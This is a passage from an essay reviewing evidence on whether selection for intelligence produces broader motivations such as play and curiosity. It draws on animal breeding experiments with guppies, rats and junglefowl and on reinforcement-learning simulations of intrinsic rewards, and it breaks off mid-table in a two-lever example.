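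Burghardt agrees that the bees' behavior resembles play in other animals, according to Refractor. Galpayage Dona and colleagues acknowledge that the bees may have been responding to a lack of stimulation in the laboratory. The behavior could still be play, since Burghardt's criteria allow for mild boredom, but this leaves open whether wild bees do anything similar.

If the bees were playing, play does not require a large brain, and a motivation to play is poor evidence of selection for high intelligence. Larger-brained animals might still play more often or more flexibly. One could object that the criteria for play are too lenient and that ball rolling differs in kind from play in apes. That would preserve the link between play and intelligence, but it would also cast doubt on surveys that combine many kinds of play in one score.

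### What play is for, and what it reveals about motivation

In 1896 the philosopher Karl Groos proposed that play lets young animals practice skills they will need as adults. The evidence for this is mixed. It is plausible for kittens that pounce on string, but Kaplan cites research finding that play fighting among wild meerkats did not affect their later success in fights. A more recent proposal is that play trains animals for the unexpected. A young animal that has often lost its balance in play might recover faster when it slips while fleeing. Another proposal is that play helps the brain develop. In support of this, play in young rodents and cats peaks at about the age when the cerebellum is most open to change.

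If any of these accounts is right, play probably involves a terminal motivation. Its benefits come much later, and a kitten is very unlikely to pounce on string because it foresees that doing so will make it a better hunter. The simplest way for selection to get kittens to practice is to make pouncing attractive in itself. (An agent that could foresee the benefits might practice without any such motivation, which is one reason for thinking that machines need no drive to play.)

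Other accounts hold that play brings immediate benefits, such as exercise or relief from stress. Again, an animal is unlikely to play in order to get fit, but it could notice that playing when stressed makes it feel better and play for that reason. Adult male rats may also use play to get along with a rival or to test him, though they may enjoy it too. Low-ranking males start play fights with the dominant male more often than with other rats, and behave more like juveniles when he attacks. Unfamiliar males often settle which of them is dominant by play fighting, and fight seriously only if that fails.

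Burghardt argues that some play may have had no function when it first evolved. According to his surplus resource theory, animals play when they have energy, time and safety to spare. Mammals and birds often have all three while their parents feed and protect them. Most reptiles get no parental care, and their metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's, which would help explain why they seldom play. Selection could later have given this play a function, such as practice.

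Surplus play isn't necessarily evidence of a new motivation. A well-fed kitten might pounce on string because its motivation to hunt is easily triggered when it has nothing more urgent to do. It would be pouncing for the sake of pouncing, but with the same motivation as any hunting cat. Rats provide better evidence of a separate motivation. They prefer places where they have played with other rats, which shows that social play is itself rewarding.

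The theory could also explain why larger-brained orders play more. Large brains take a long time to grow, so young animals with large brains often depend on their parents for longer, which gives them more opportunity to play. Selection for intelligence could then increase play indirectly, by lengthening childhood, without making animals any more motivated to play. Comparisons between species can hardly show whether larger-brained animals are more motivated to play or only have more opportunity. But in breeding experiments, such as one on junglefowl bred for tameness, researchers can change one trait and measure what happens to others.

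## Whether selection for intelligence causes broader motivations

Intelligent, playful species also tend to differ from other species in diet, lifespan and upbringing, so comparing species can't establish whether selection for intelligence caused their broader motivations (premise 4). Breeding experiments can test this better. Researchers select animals to breed for one trait, raise all the offspring in the same conditions, and see what else changes over the generations.

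### Guppies bred for large and small brains

The most direct experiment bred guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad, for larger or smaller brains. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. The researchers started with three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs. They could weigh a guppy's brain only by killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first. They then scored each pair by how much heavier or lighter the parents' brains were than their body length predicted. Offspring of the top 20% of pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom 20% founded a small-brained line. The researchers repeated this in each generation and never mated siblings.

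How fast such lines diverge depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. In the breeder's equation, the change in one generation equals heritability multiplied by how far the chosen parents differ from the average. The heritability of brain size in male guppies was about 0.45, so if the chosen parents had brains 10% above average, their offspring's brains should be about 4.5% above average.

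Three populations are better evidence than one because a small breeding line changes by chance as well as by selection. A large-brained line might become bold only because a few of its founders happened to be bold. If chance were the only cause, all three large-brained lines would be bolder than their small-brained counterparts one time in eight.

After two generations, the brains of large-brained females were 9.0% heavier for their body size than those of small-brained females (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015, *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*). After three generations, the difference was 10.3%. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*). These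 differences are small compared with those between, say, a crow and a pigeon.

The large-brained fish learned some things faster. In the mate search study, 36 males had to swim through a maze with two dead ends to reach a female, once a day for two weeks. The two groups did not clearly differ on the first day, but over the last three days large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and small-brained males 86. In an earlier experiment, large-brained females were better than small-brained ones at learning whether two symbols or four meant food, but large-brained males were not.

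Once every male could finish the maze unaided, the large-brained males left the starting compartment about as promptly as the other group. Kotrschal and colleagues take this as a sign that the two groups were similarly motivated. It is reasonable evidence that the large-brained males were not just keener to reach the female, although a male could leave promptly and then move slowly through the maze.

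Boussard and colleagues gave 96 females a harder task. Each fish learned that food lay under a red disc or a yellow one. After 30 trials the researchers switched the colors, and they did this ten times. Both groups made more mistakes as the switches went on, whereas a fish that grasped the general rule, to change color when the old one no longer leads to food, should have made fewer. On the last day, large-brained fish chose correctly 68% of the time and small-brained fish 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

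The large-brained females did learn faster within each set of 30 trials, but they also made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch. Boussard and colleagues attribute these mistakes to better memory, because the fish had to remember the old color over a two-day break to choose it wrongly. The mistakes could also reflect a stronger habit. So selection for brain size improved some kinds of learning, but there is little sign that it produced a general ability to work out rules. The experiment may therefore be a weak test of premise 4, because if the fish did not become much more generally intelligent, there was little reason to expect their motivations to change.

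### Bolder fish that were slower to try new food

Some of the guppies' other behavior did change. In Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, researchers filmed 72 fish, one at a time, for 15 minutes each in a bare, round arena. A frightened guppy swims fast around the wall. As it calms down, it slows and turns more, and the researchers measured exploration by the increase in turning.

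Large-brained fish calmed down sooner, and their turning increased faster. In the researchers' statistical model, turning per centimeter rose by a factor of about 2.3 in large-brained fish and about 1.9 in small-brained fish for every tenfold increase in time. Large-brained females also moved into the exposed center of the arena more, but males did not. Separate tests found no difference in swimming ability.

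These results are probably less certain than the published figures suggest. The analysis used about 3,000 readings from the 72 fish, but readings from the same fish are not independent evidence of how quickly turning increases. The analysis seems to have allowed for differences between fish in their average turning, but not in how quickly it increased.

It is also doubtful that the large-brained fish were more curious. The researchers' explanation is that these fish needed less time to work out that the arena was safe, or were better able to cope if it wasn't. In support of this, large-brained fish released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined in a small beaker under bright light, although the groups had similar levels beforehand. If that explanation is right, greater intelligence made it easier for the fish to explore but didn't make them more motivated to do so.

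Large-brained guppies were more reluctant than small-brained ones to eat an unfamiliar food. The fish had always eaten flakes and brine shrimp from the surface or the open water. Once a day for a week, the researchers offered 48 of them a pellet that sank to the bottom. They estimated from their model that, on a given day, a typical small-brained female had about a 90% chance of eating from the pellet and a typical large-brained female about 78%. For males, the chances were about 42% for small-brained fish and 22% for large-brained fish.

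Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that the large-brained fish had formed stronger feeding routines. They might instead have been more afraid of new food, or fussier. Lack of appetite is a less likely explanation. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference in how much the two groups ate when they had plenty of bite-sized pellets, although the large-brained lines had smaller guts and their females grew more slowly when young. Whatever the reason, the large-brained fish's response to new food is the opposite of what we would expect if selection for larger brains had made guppies generally more attracted to novelty.

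Guppies also collect information by swimming up to a predator and looking at it, which is dangerous. Van der Bijl and colleagues tested 336 fish, alone or in groups of two or four, with a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid, one of the guppy's natural predators. Large-brained females made fewer than half as many inspections as small-brained females, and their inspections were shorter. Brain size made no clear difference in males.

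Van der Bijl and colleagues suggest that large-brained females may learn more from each look, and so need fewer. An earlier experiment found that large-brained females also survived better among real predators. If they do need fewer looks because they learn more from each one, intelligence can make an animal seek *less* information when getting it is dangerous. An animal that wanted information for its own sake might have kept looking.

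Breeding for brain size also changed the males' appearance. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) reports that large-brained males had 12% larger orange spots, 32% more iridescent area, longer tails and longer genitalia, but similar testes and sperm counts. These differences probably arose because some of the same genes affect both brain and body, or because the large-brained males were healthier in general, rather than because intelligence changed their appearance. When the researchers kept males in single-sex groups, the large-brained ones were in better condition.

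The same could be true of boldness. A breeding experiment can show that selecting for one trait changed another without showing that the first trait caused the second. This distinction matters for premise 5, which extends the argument to AI. If intelligence itself made animals explore, it might have the same effect in other intelligent systems, but a side effect of guppy genes would not appear in them.

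Other researchers bred guppies for a larger telencephalon alone. This is the front part of the brain, which biologists usually associate with advanced thinking. After five generations, it was about 10% larger in one set of lines than in the other. In *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy*, Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2024) filmed 120 groups of eight fish and found no clear difference between the lines in speed, turning, how close together the fish stayed, or their distance from the center of the arena. An earlier study of these lines had also found no difference in boldness. Fish may be more or less bold in a group than alone, so this study doesn't repeat the first experiment. Still, it doesn't support the idea that more brain tissue for thinking makes guppies more exploratory.

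### Maze-bright rats and the motivation for food

Breeding animals for good performance is different from breeding them for large brains, because performance depends partly on what the animals want. In the classic example, the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats in the 1920s by how many errors they made in a maze. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* describes a maze with 17 junctions where the rat had to turn left or right. Tryon mated the best performers with each other and the worst with each other. After seven generations, almost every "maze-bright" rat made fewer errors than almost every "maze-dull" one.

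Some psychologists have wondered whether the experimenters' expectations produced the difference between Tryon's strains. In a 1963 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that ordinary rats were bright or dull, and the "bright" ones then appeared to do slightly better. But *Tryon's Rat Experiment* points out that a machine ran Tryon's maze and recorded the errors, so nobody handled the rats during testing. That difference was also much larger than the one Rosenthal and Fode found.

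The bright rats were not more intelligent in general. A rat could solve this maze by learning a sequence of turns, or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats. In 1946 the psychologist Edward Tolman and colleagues tested both strains on a different problem. They blocked a familiar roundabout route to food and offered the rats many new paths, one of which led straight there. About as many dull rats as bright ones took the shortcut.

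In 1949 the psychologist L. V. Searle gave both strains a wide range of tests and found that much of the difference was in motivation and emotion. The bright rats were strongly motivated by food, less eager than the dull rats to escape from water, and timid in open spaces. The dull rats were less interested in food and seemed afraid of the maze's moving parts. Searle found no evidence that the bright rats were better learners overall. The technology site Gizmodo cites a study with the stronger conclusion that the strains differed in motivation but not at all in ability.

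Suppose a rat's maze score is the sum of its learning ability and its desire for food, and that the two vary independently. The highest scorers will tend to have a lot of both, so breeding from them selects for both. If the two traits vary equally among the rats but desire for food is twice as heritable, the breeder's equation predicts that desire for food will increase twice as fast as learning ability, even though the experimenter only wanted to breed better learners.

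Emotions can have the same effect. *Avoidance learning and failure to learn in two strains of rats* describes rats that researchers bred for high or low emotionality, judged by their behavior in an open arena. The two strains differed in how well they learned to avoid a shock, apparently because fear interfered with the movements they had to make. An earlier test found no significant difference in intelligence between the strains.

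Tryon's rats are therefore a reason for caution about premise 4. Selection for performance may make an animal want the reward more without giving it any new motivation. In the wild, by contrast, no single reward determines success. An animal that was single-minded about food would do badly at finding mates and avoiding predators, so natural selection is less likely to favor one drive at the expense of the rest. But that is a reason to expect animals to have several drives whether or not they are intelligent.

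The guppy experiment largely avoids Tryon's problem, because the researchers selected fish by weighing brains, not by observing behavior. The problem is harder to avoid in studies of wild animals. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, note that differences in motivation and fear make it hard to measure cognitive ability in the wild and to tell how much of it is heritable.

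### Mice that explore more and learn better

Researchers can also test whether exploration goes with general intelligence by comparing individuals within a population. In the 2000s, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave genetically varied mice a set of learning tasks, including finding a platform in water, following a smell to food and avoiding a bright light. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A strong desire for food could not explain the whole pattern, because some tasks offered an escape instead. The better learners also explored more in an open arena.

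This could mean that exploring makes mice better learners, since an active mouse encounters more to learn from. To test this explanation in 2008, the researchers repeatedly put young mice in new environments, which made them more exploratory but did not improve their learning. The experiment can't rule out that a whole lifetime of exploring would help, but it suggests that exploration was not the reason some mice learned better.

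The argument from animals would be better supported if learning ability affected exploration, rather than the reverse. A 2011 study from the same laboratory found evidence that it does, but through habituation, the process by which an animal stops reacting to something harmless. Good learners get used to a new place sooner, and so venture into its exposed areas sooner. Kotrschal and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the large-brained guppies. The agreement between two very different species is notable, but neither result requires the better learners to have any additional terminal motivation. They could explore more because they stop being afraid sooner, which gives them more time to act on whatever curiosity they already had.

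### Tame junglefowl

Breeding can also change play without any selection for intelligence. Researchers in Sweden bred one line of red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, for low fear of humans and another for high fear. They tested each bird at 12 weeks of age with a moving person in a small arena, then bred the next generation from the calmest and most frightened birds.

*Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* (Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen, 2025) studied 38 chicks of the tame line and 75 of the fearful line after about 14 generations. The researchers put groups of three or four into a larger pen with hay, a perch and a hanging chain for half an hour at a time, on 15 days between the ages of 6 and 53 days. Partway through each session they added a rubber worm, and later a box with live mealworms. They counted 14 kinds of behavior that resemble play.

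Tame chicks played more overall than fearful chicks, with more running, wing flapping and chasing with objects, but they sparred less. Domestic chickens likewise play more with objects and less with each other than junglefowl do. But domestic rats play more with each other than wild rats do, so taming doesn't affect every species in the same way.

The tame birds play more even though their brains are smaller for their body size than those of the fearful birds, so an increase in play does not require a larger brain. Their cerebellum, which helps control movement, is relatively larger, and this may be why they run and flap more. Oscarsson and colleagues also suggest that the tame birds are less stressed, which fits the general finding that animals play mostly when they feel safe.

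The experiment used only one line of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Pecking at a rubber worm may be a mistaken attempt to eat it, and the researchers acknowledge that the chicks' behavior may not fully meet the usual criteria for play. The tame chicks may also have been no more motivated to play than the others, but had less fear suppressing their play. Even so, the experiment shows that selection on temperament can produce differences in play that someone comparing species might have attributed to intelligence.

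### How a common cause could produce the pattern

If selection for intelligence did not make intelligent species curious and playful, something else about their lives may have favored intelligence as well as curiosity and playfulness. The table shows how this could work with 100 invented species, half of them ecological generalists and half specialists. Among generalists, 80% have large brains and 80% are curious. Among specialists, both figures are 20%. Within each group, brain size and curiosity are unrelated.

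| Species | Large-brained | Curious among these | Small-brained | Curious among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generalists | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| 50 specialists | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All 100 | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Large-brained species are more than twice as likely to be curious when all the species are pooled, even though brain size has no effect on curiosity. Controlling for phylogeny would not remove this pattern if the species had evolved their diets independently. A researcher would have to compare large-brained and small-brained species separately among generalists and specialists.

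A varied diet could plausibly cause both intelligence and broader motivations. An animal that eats many foods benefits from learning how to handle each one and from trying new ones. The ManyBirds study found that birds with broader diets were less neophobic, but it did not include brain size. Sol and colleagues describe a smaller comparison of five bird species that feed together in Barbados. Grackles and bullfinches did better than pigeons and doves on tests of neophobia, habituation and problem-solving, but they also have larger brains for their size and feed more opportunistically, so the comparison can't separate the effects of intelligence and diet.

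Long life could work in a similar way. What an animal learns when young is worth more if the animal has decades to use it, and long-lived species often have a long, protected childhood in which to play.

A complicated social life might favor intelligence, because an animal benefits from keeping track of allies and rivals. It also gives the animal playmates, and companions whose reactions show what is safe to touch. Safety from predators gives animals time both to learn and to play. The junglefowl and zoo orangutans show that greater safety can increase exploration or play without any selection for intelligence.

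These causes are hard to separate because they often occur together. Apes, for example, have varied diets, long lives, complicated societies and fairly few predators. The causes may also affect each other, and according to one theory of how large brains evolved, intelligence is itself one reason some animals live long.

### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behavior protects animals from changes that would otherwise kill them. A bird that can invent a new way to feed may survive when its usual food runs out. Living longer then gives the bird more time to benefit from a brain that took years to grow.

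Birds that stay through harsh winters should therefore have larger brains than birds that migrate to avoid them. Sol and colleagues report that they do, and that migratory species also innovate less. Ferran Sayol and colleagues tested the idea with a statistical model in which brain size changes at random along the family tree but selection pulls it toward a favored value. Their results were consistent with selection for larger brains in birds that stay and breed in highly seasonal places, and for smaller brains in birds that migrate.

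The direction of causation is still uncertain, because already having large brains may have allowed some birds to stop migrating. Species that innovate more also do better in new environments and are less likely to go extinct when people alter their habitat. This suggests that flexible behavior protects animals, but protection today does not show why the behavior first evolved.

Evidence from living animals is mixed on whether selection favors intelligence. Australian magpies that did better on a set of cognitive tests raised more young, but the birds' learning ability did not appear very heritable, so selection might change it little. Female great tits that solved a problem laid more eggs but deserted their nests more often. Among pheasants released into the wild, those that had been slower at reversal learning as chicks survived better. Sol and colleagues note that the benefit of flexible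 behavior could be hard to detect when it works well, because if nearly every animal in a population is flexible enough to survive, there will be few differences in survival to measure.

The hypothesis explains why animals in changeable places might be intelligent, but not directly why they would be curious. A bird that already knew its surroundings would usually do better than one that only started trying new things when food ran out, so changeable habitats might also favor exploration when food is plentiful. The habitat would then be a common cause of intelligence and curiosity.

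If selection for intelligence increases play only by lengthening childhood, premise 4 is true in a sense. But then we would have no reason to expect an intelligent agent that never had a protected childhood to be motivated to play.

### Intelligent specialists and small-brained generalists

Studying intelligent specialists and small-brained generalists can help determine whether intelligence or a varied diet makes animals curious and playful. If intelligence is the cause, the intelligent specialists should be curious and playful. If a varied diet is the cause, the small-brained generalists should be instead.

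The jumping spider *Portia* has a tiny brain and specializes in hunting other spiders, but it can solve at least one problem unrelated to hunting. In 2001 Robert Jackson and colleagues placed these spiders on a small island in a tray of water. A spider could try to escape by leaping or swimming, and the researchers controlled which method brought it closer to the edge. Spiders tended to repeat a method that had worked and switch after one that had failed. There is no good evidence that they play or explore for its own sake, which counts slightly against the idea that skill at solving problems brings broad motivations. However, one flexible choice between two methods is far from general intelligence, and few researchers have looked for play in spiders.

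Food-storing birds show why it matters whether an ability is general or specialized. Clark's nutcracker has an exceptional memory for places, yet Boussard and colleagues cite a comparison in which pinyon jays were faster at solving a series of discrimination problems. Like nutcrackers, pinyon jays depend heavily on pine seeds, so a broader diet is unlikely to explain the difference. Their social life may explain it, since they live in much larger flocks.

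Mountain chickadees also store food. Those with better spatial memory are more likely to survive the winter, and the ability is highly heritable. This is some of the best evidence that natural selection can improve an animal's mind in the wild. But the memory that selection improved serves one purpose, finding food, and being better at that gives a chickadee no obvious reason to want anything new.

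Killer whales are the strongest case of an intelligent specialist with broad motivations. They have very large brains, yet some populations off the Pacific coast of North America live mostly on salmon, while others eat mammals such as seals. These diets can be very rigid. In 1970, three captured killer whales from a mammal-eating population refused fish for about 75 days, and one died before the other two began to eat fish.

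But killer whales also do things that don't bring them food. Salmon-eating killer whales have chased and sometimes killed porpoises without eating them, and in 1987 several began carrying dead salmon on their heads. The porpoise chases may be practice for hunting, though this doesn't rule out play. So an animal does not need a varied diet to have varied motivations. This fits the claim that intelligence causes broader motivations, but killer whales are also long-lived and highly social and have no natural predators, and any of these could explain the variety.

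The evidence from small-brained generalists is also mixed. Brown rats eat almost anything and have fairly small brains for their size. They play, work for food when free food is available, and investigate new places, although wild rats may avoid a new object near their food for days. Bumblebees feed on many kinds of flowers, and their ball rolling may be play. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter but shows no sign of curiosity. Animals can therefore be curious without a large brain, but a varied diet alone doesn't make them curious.

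The table compares four animals by the proposed causes. The last column includes behavior that may only resemble play.

| Animal | Large brain for its size | Varied diet | Long life | Social | Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon-eating killer whale | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Octopus | For an invertebrate | Yes | No | Mostly no | Probably |
| Brown rat | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bumblebee | No | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |

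None of the proposed causes is present in all four animals, so none seems to be necessary for play. Several causes may each be enough, or these animals may play for unrelated reasons. Four hand-picked animals can't show which causes matter most.

Raccoons and Virginia opossums make a closer comparison, since both eat almost anything and they often live in the same woods and towns. Raccoons have much larger brains, even relative to body size, and are far better known for opening containers and handling unfamiliar things. This favors intelligence over diet as the explanation for the difference in behavior. But raccoons also have unusually sensitive front paws, so they may handle things more because they learn more by touch.

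## Why natural selection would build several drives

Premise 4 is that selection for intelligence caused broader motivations, but it needs a mechanism. Natural selection usually builds animals with several drives. This is puzzling because selection favors whatever leads to more offspring, so the ideal animal might seem to be one that wants only offspring and treats food, water and everything else as means. Computer simulations suggest a reason, and also suggest that it gets weaker as an agent becomes more capable.

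### Searching for the best reward

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) models evolution as a search with a learner inside it. The learner is a program that receives a number, called a reward, after each action, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward. A reward function is the rule that sets the number. The search has five steps:

1. Choose a reward function.
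2. Put a learner with that reward function into a randomly chosen environment, and let it learn for its whole lifetime.
3. Score the lifetime by a separate measure, fitness. The learner never sees this score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in other environments and average the scores.
5. Do the same for every other reward function, and keep the one with the highest average.

The best reward function is the *r* that maximizes E[F(*h*)]. Here *h* is everything that happens in the lifetime of a learner that uses *r*, F(*h*) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over environments.

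In this model, whatever is rewarding from the start of life corresponds to a terminal motivation, because the learner pursues it without first learning that it leads to something else. The search includes a reward function that copies fitness. If that function always performed best, we would expect selection to produce animals that want only fitness.

In the first experiment, the learner lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Their locations varied between environments. Fitness was the number of steps on which the learner was not hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but the learner could not eat while thirsty. The table shows the best of the 3,240 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried.

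| Learner's state | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most, because the learner was hungry nearly all the time. Neither state adds to fitness, but the best reward function gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. Every reward function that did better than one that copied fitness also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the learner didn't eat enough.

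A learner rewarded only for eating could have discovered that drinking made eating possible. But it would have had to rediscover this in every lifetime, even though it was true in every environment. The best reward function built this fact in, so the learner only had to discover what varied between environments, such as the route from the water to the food.

The second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. The learner could get food from two boxes, but the food escaped unless the learner ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Even so, the best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box more rewarding than anything else a hungry learner could do without food (−0.01 compared with −0.05). The learner therefore practiced opening empty boxes for half its life and could eat as soon as food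 appeared. A learner with the best fitness-copying reward still had to find out that opening boxes led to food.

This resembles the behavior of the rhesus monkeys that learned to open a puzzle without a food reward. But unlike the monkeys, the simulated learner had never eaten, so it could not have learned to associate handling things with food.

Eating is only a step toward having offspring, so Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that hunger and curiosity differ only in degree. Eating usually contributes to reproduction more directly than play does, but selection can make either rewarding if that leads to more offspring.

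The simulations show that rewards for other things can be best, but not how often they are. The researchers made thirst prevent eating, and they set how quickly the boxes closed so that going back and forth between the two would be worthwhile. They also chose which features of the world a reward function could respond to. If opening boxes had been dangerous, the search might well have found a reward function that discouraged it.

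### What limited agents gain from extra rewards

The box-opening learner did not live long enough to learn the best behavior from meals alone. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied other limits, including poor foresight and poor memory. Their agent was a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor.

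The researchers varied how many moves ahead the bird could plan. For each number of moves, they searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a bonus for doing something the bird had not done recently. The bonus was proportional to 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This value is 0 if the bird took the action there one step ago and 0.9 if it last did so ten steps ago.

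The bonus often helped a great deal when a bird could plan some moves ahead, but fewer than eight. When such a bird couldn't see how any of its moves would lead to a worm, the bonus gave it a reason to search places it had not visited lately. At some levels of foresight, the bonus helped at least as much as planning two more moves ahead. It made no difference to a bird that could plan eight moves ahead, which could always find a route to the worm, or to a bird with no foresight, which moved at random whatever the rewards were.

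In the next experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it needed to, but it could not see the worm until reaching it or remember which corridors it had already checked. The table shows the number of worms eaten over 200,000 steps, calculated from the researchers' averages.

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 2 |
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating, with the bonus | 14,900 |
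| Remembers where it has looked, no bonus | 23,100 |

The first bird got stuck because its faulty model of the world predicted worms where the bird had found them before. The bonus got the third bird moving again, even though its model was just as faulty. But the bird with a good memory did better still, without needing a bonus.

Limits can also make it useful to avoid some places. In another experiment, the bird's location sense did not work properly in a dark room in the middle of the grid. A bird rewarded only for eating kept trying to cross the room and got about 15% as many worms as one that always went around. The best reward function added a bonus for actions the bird had seldom tried and a penalty for places where its predictions kept failing. With it, the bird got 99% as many worms as the one that always went around. This mix of attraction and avoidance is a little like that of the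 wary innovators among crows and apes, though a place an animal can't predict is not the same as a new one.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from these extra rewards. Singh and colleagues quote a similar claim about evolution, which the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made in 2006. If an animal fully understood how the world works, wanting only to have as many descendants as possible would serve its fitness better than also wanting food and sex. If it lacks that understanding, selection can favor wanting intermediate things like food and sex too.

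This is a problem for premise 4, because if extra motivations make up for poor foresight and memory, selection for more intelligence should reduce the need for them. Part of the premise may still hold, because selection can favor a drive to make discoveries only if the animal is able to use them. A rat that remembers where it found an open drain gains more from exploring than one that forgets. Curiosity could therefore increase with intelligence up to some point, beyond which animals depend on it less. The experiment on foresight supports this only weakly, because the bird with no foresight could not respond to any reward. Even if there is such a point, the simulations do not show whether crows and apes are below or above it.

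### A separate learner for each need

An agent with several needs can combine them into one reward or learn about each separately. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared these designs. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and could see only the squares next to it. It had to raise its internal level of each resource, like blood sugar or body water, from 0.5 to 5 and keep it there. Each level fell by 0.004 per step, so it would drop from 5 to 0 in 1,250 steps if the agent stopped collecting that resource.

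One agent had a single neural network that learned from one combined reward for bringing all four levels closer to their targets. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one level. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, so the second agent's better performance was not due to size. At each step, the second agent's networks each rated the four possible moves, and the agent made the move with the highest total. For example, if the food network rates north at 3 and east at 1, and the water network rates north at 0 and east at 2.5, the agent moves east because east totals 3.5 and north totals 3.

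The food network then learns about a place it would not have chosen. Dulberg and colleagues suggest this is why the agent with four networks needed almost no deliberate exploration. Programs of this kind usually start with many random moves and make fewer over time. The single network did better when this phase was longer, up to 10,000 steps. The four networks matched or beat the best single networks when only 1% of their moves were random from the start. An agent can therefore explore as a side effect of having several drives, without any curiosity.

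The agent with four networks also brought the levels to their targets sooner and was less disrupted by a shock. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers held one level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The agent with four networks kept the other three levels steady. In the agent with one network, those levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

Part of that difference may come from the formula for the combined reward. It raises each level's distance from its target to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. The agent's reward is how much this total falls. If one level is 2 units from its target and the rest are on target, moving it 1 unit closer lowers the total from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. If another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 units too high, the same improvement lowers the total from about 225.036 to 225.002, for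 a reward of only 0.03. The single network therefore got almost no reward for meeting its other needs while one level was stuck, a problem the separate networks did not have. A different formula might have narrowed the gap.

A later study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), tested the two designs in a wider range of simulated environments. Agents with separate learners again explored without being made to and coped better with change, and they kept doing well as the number of needs grew. Both studies, however, used simulations with simple needs. In the 2022 experiment, the resources never ran out, and the agent just added up its networks' ratings, whereas an animal may have to put one urgent need ahead of the rest.

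The experiments are also about how to organize several motivations, and don't show why an agent would have several. Both agents already had several motivations, because even the single reward counted four separate needs. Dividing a network into parts may also help for reasons unrelated to motivation. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents with modular networks were better at unfamiliar navigation tasks than agents with undivided ones, even after the undivided ones had ten times as much further training.

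### Exploring without being curious

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares objects that people use "curiosity" for three different things: the behavior of investigating surprises until they make sense, the drive that evolution used to produce this behavior in humans, and the value many people place on discovery for its own sake. Soares accepts that a capable AI will probably need the behavior, but denies that it must therefore have the drive or the value. An AI with no survival instinct could still avoid walking in front of trucks because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it. Similarly, it could investigate surprises because doing so helps it achieve some other goal.

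Instead of relying on a drive such as curiosity, an animal could calculate the value of information. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with a set of levers that give different rewards. The best strategy is to try some of them and then keep pulling the best one. A version with two levers and specific numbers lets us compare calculation with curiosity.

Lever A always pays 5 coins. The agent has never pulled lever B. There is a one in four chance that B always pays 9 coins, and otherwise it always pays 1. One pull of B will show which.

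The first pull of B pays 3 coins on average (¼ × 9 + ¾ × 1), 2 fewer than a pull of A. But B has a one in four chance of being better, in which case the agent can earn 4 more coins on every later pull. That makes the average gain 1 coin per later pull. With *n* pulls left, the net value of trying B is (*n* − 1) − 2, or *n* − 3 coins. An agent that makes this calculation will try B if it has more than three pulls left.

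Another agent considers only the next pull but gets a novelty bonus. It treats any lever it has never pulled as if the first pull paid 3 extra coins. B then seems worth 6 coins and A only 5, so this agent also tries B. After that, the bonus disappears, and both agents use whichever lever pays more. With ten pulls left, they behave identically. The table shows how their behavior can differ.

| What the agent knows about B | Pulls left | Net value of trying B | Agent that calculates | Agent with the bonus |
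|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 chance of 9 coins, otherwise 1 | 10 | 7 | Tries B | Tries B |
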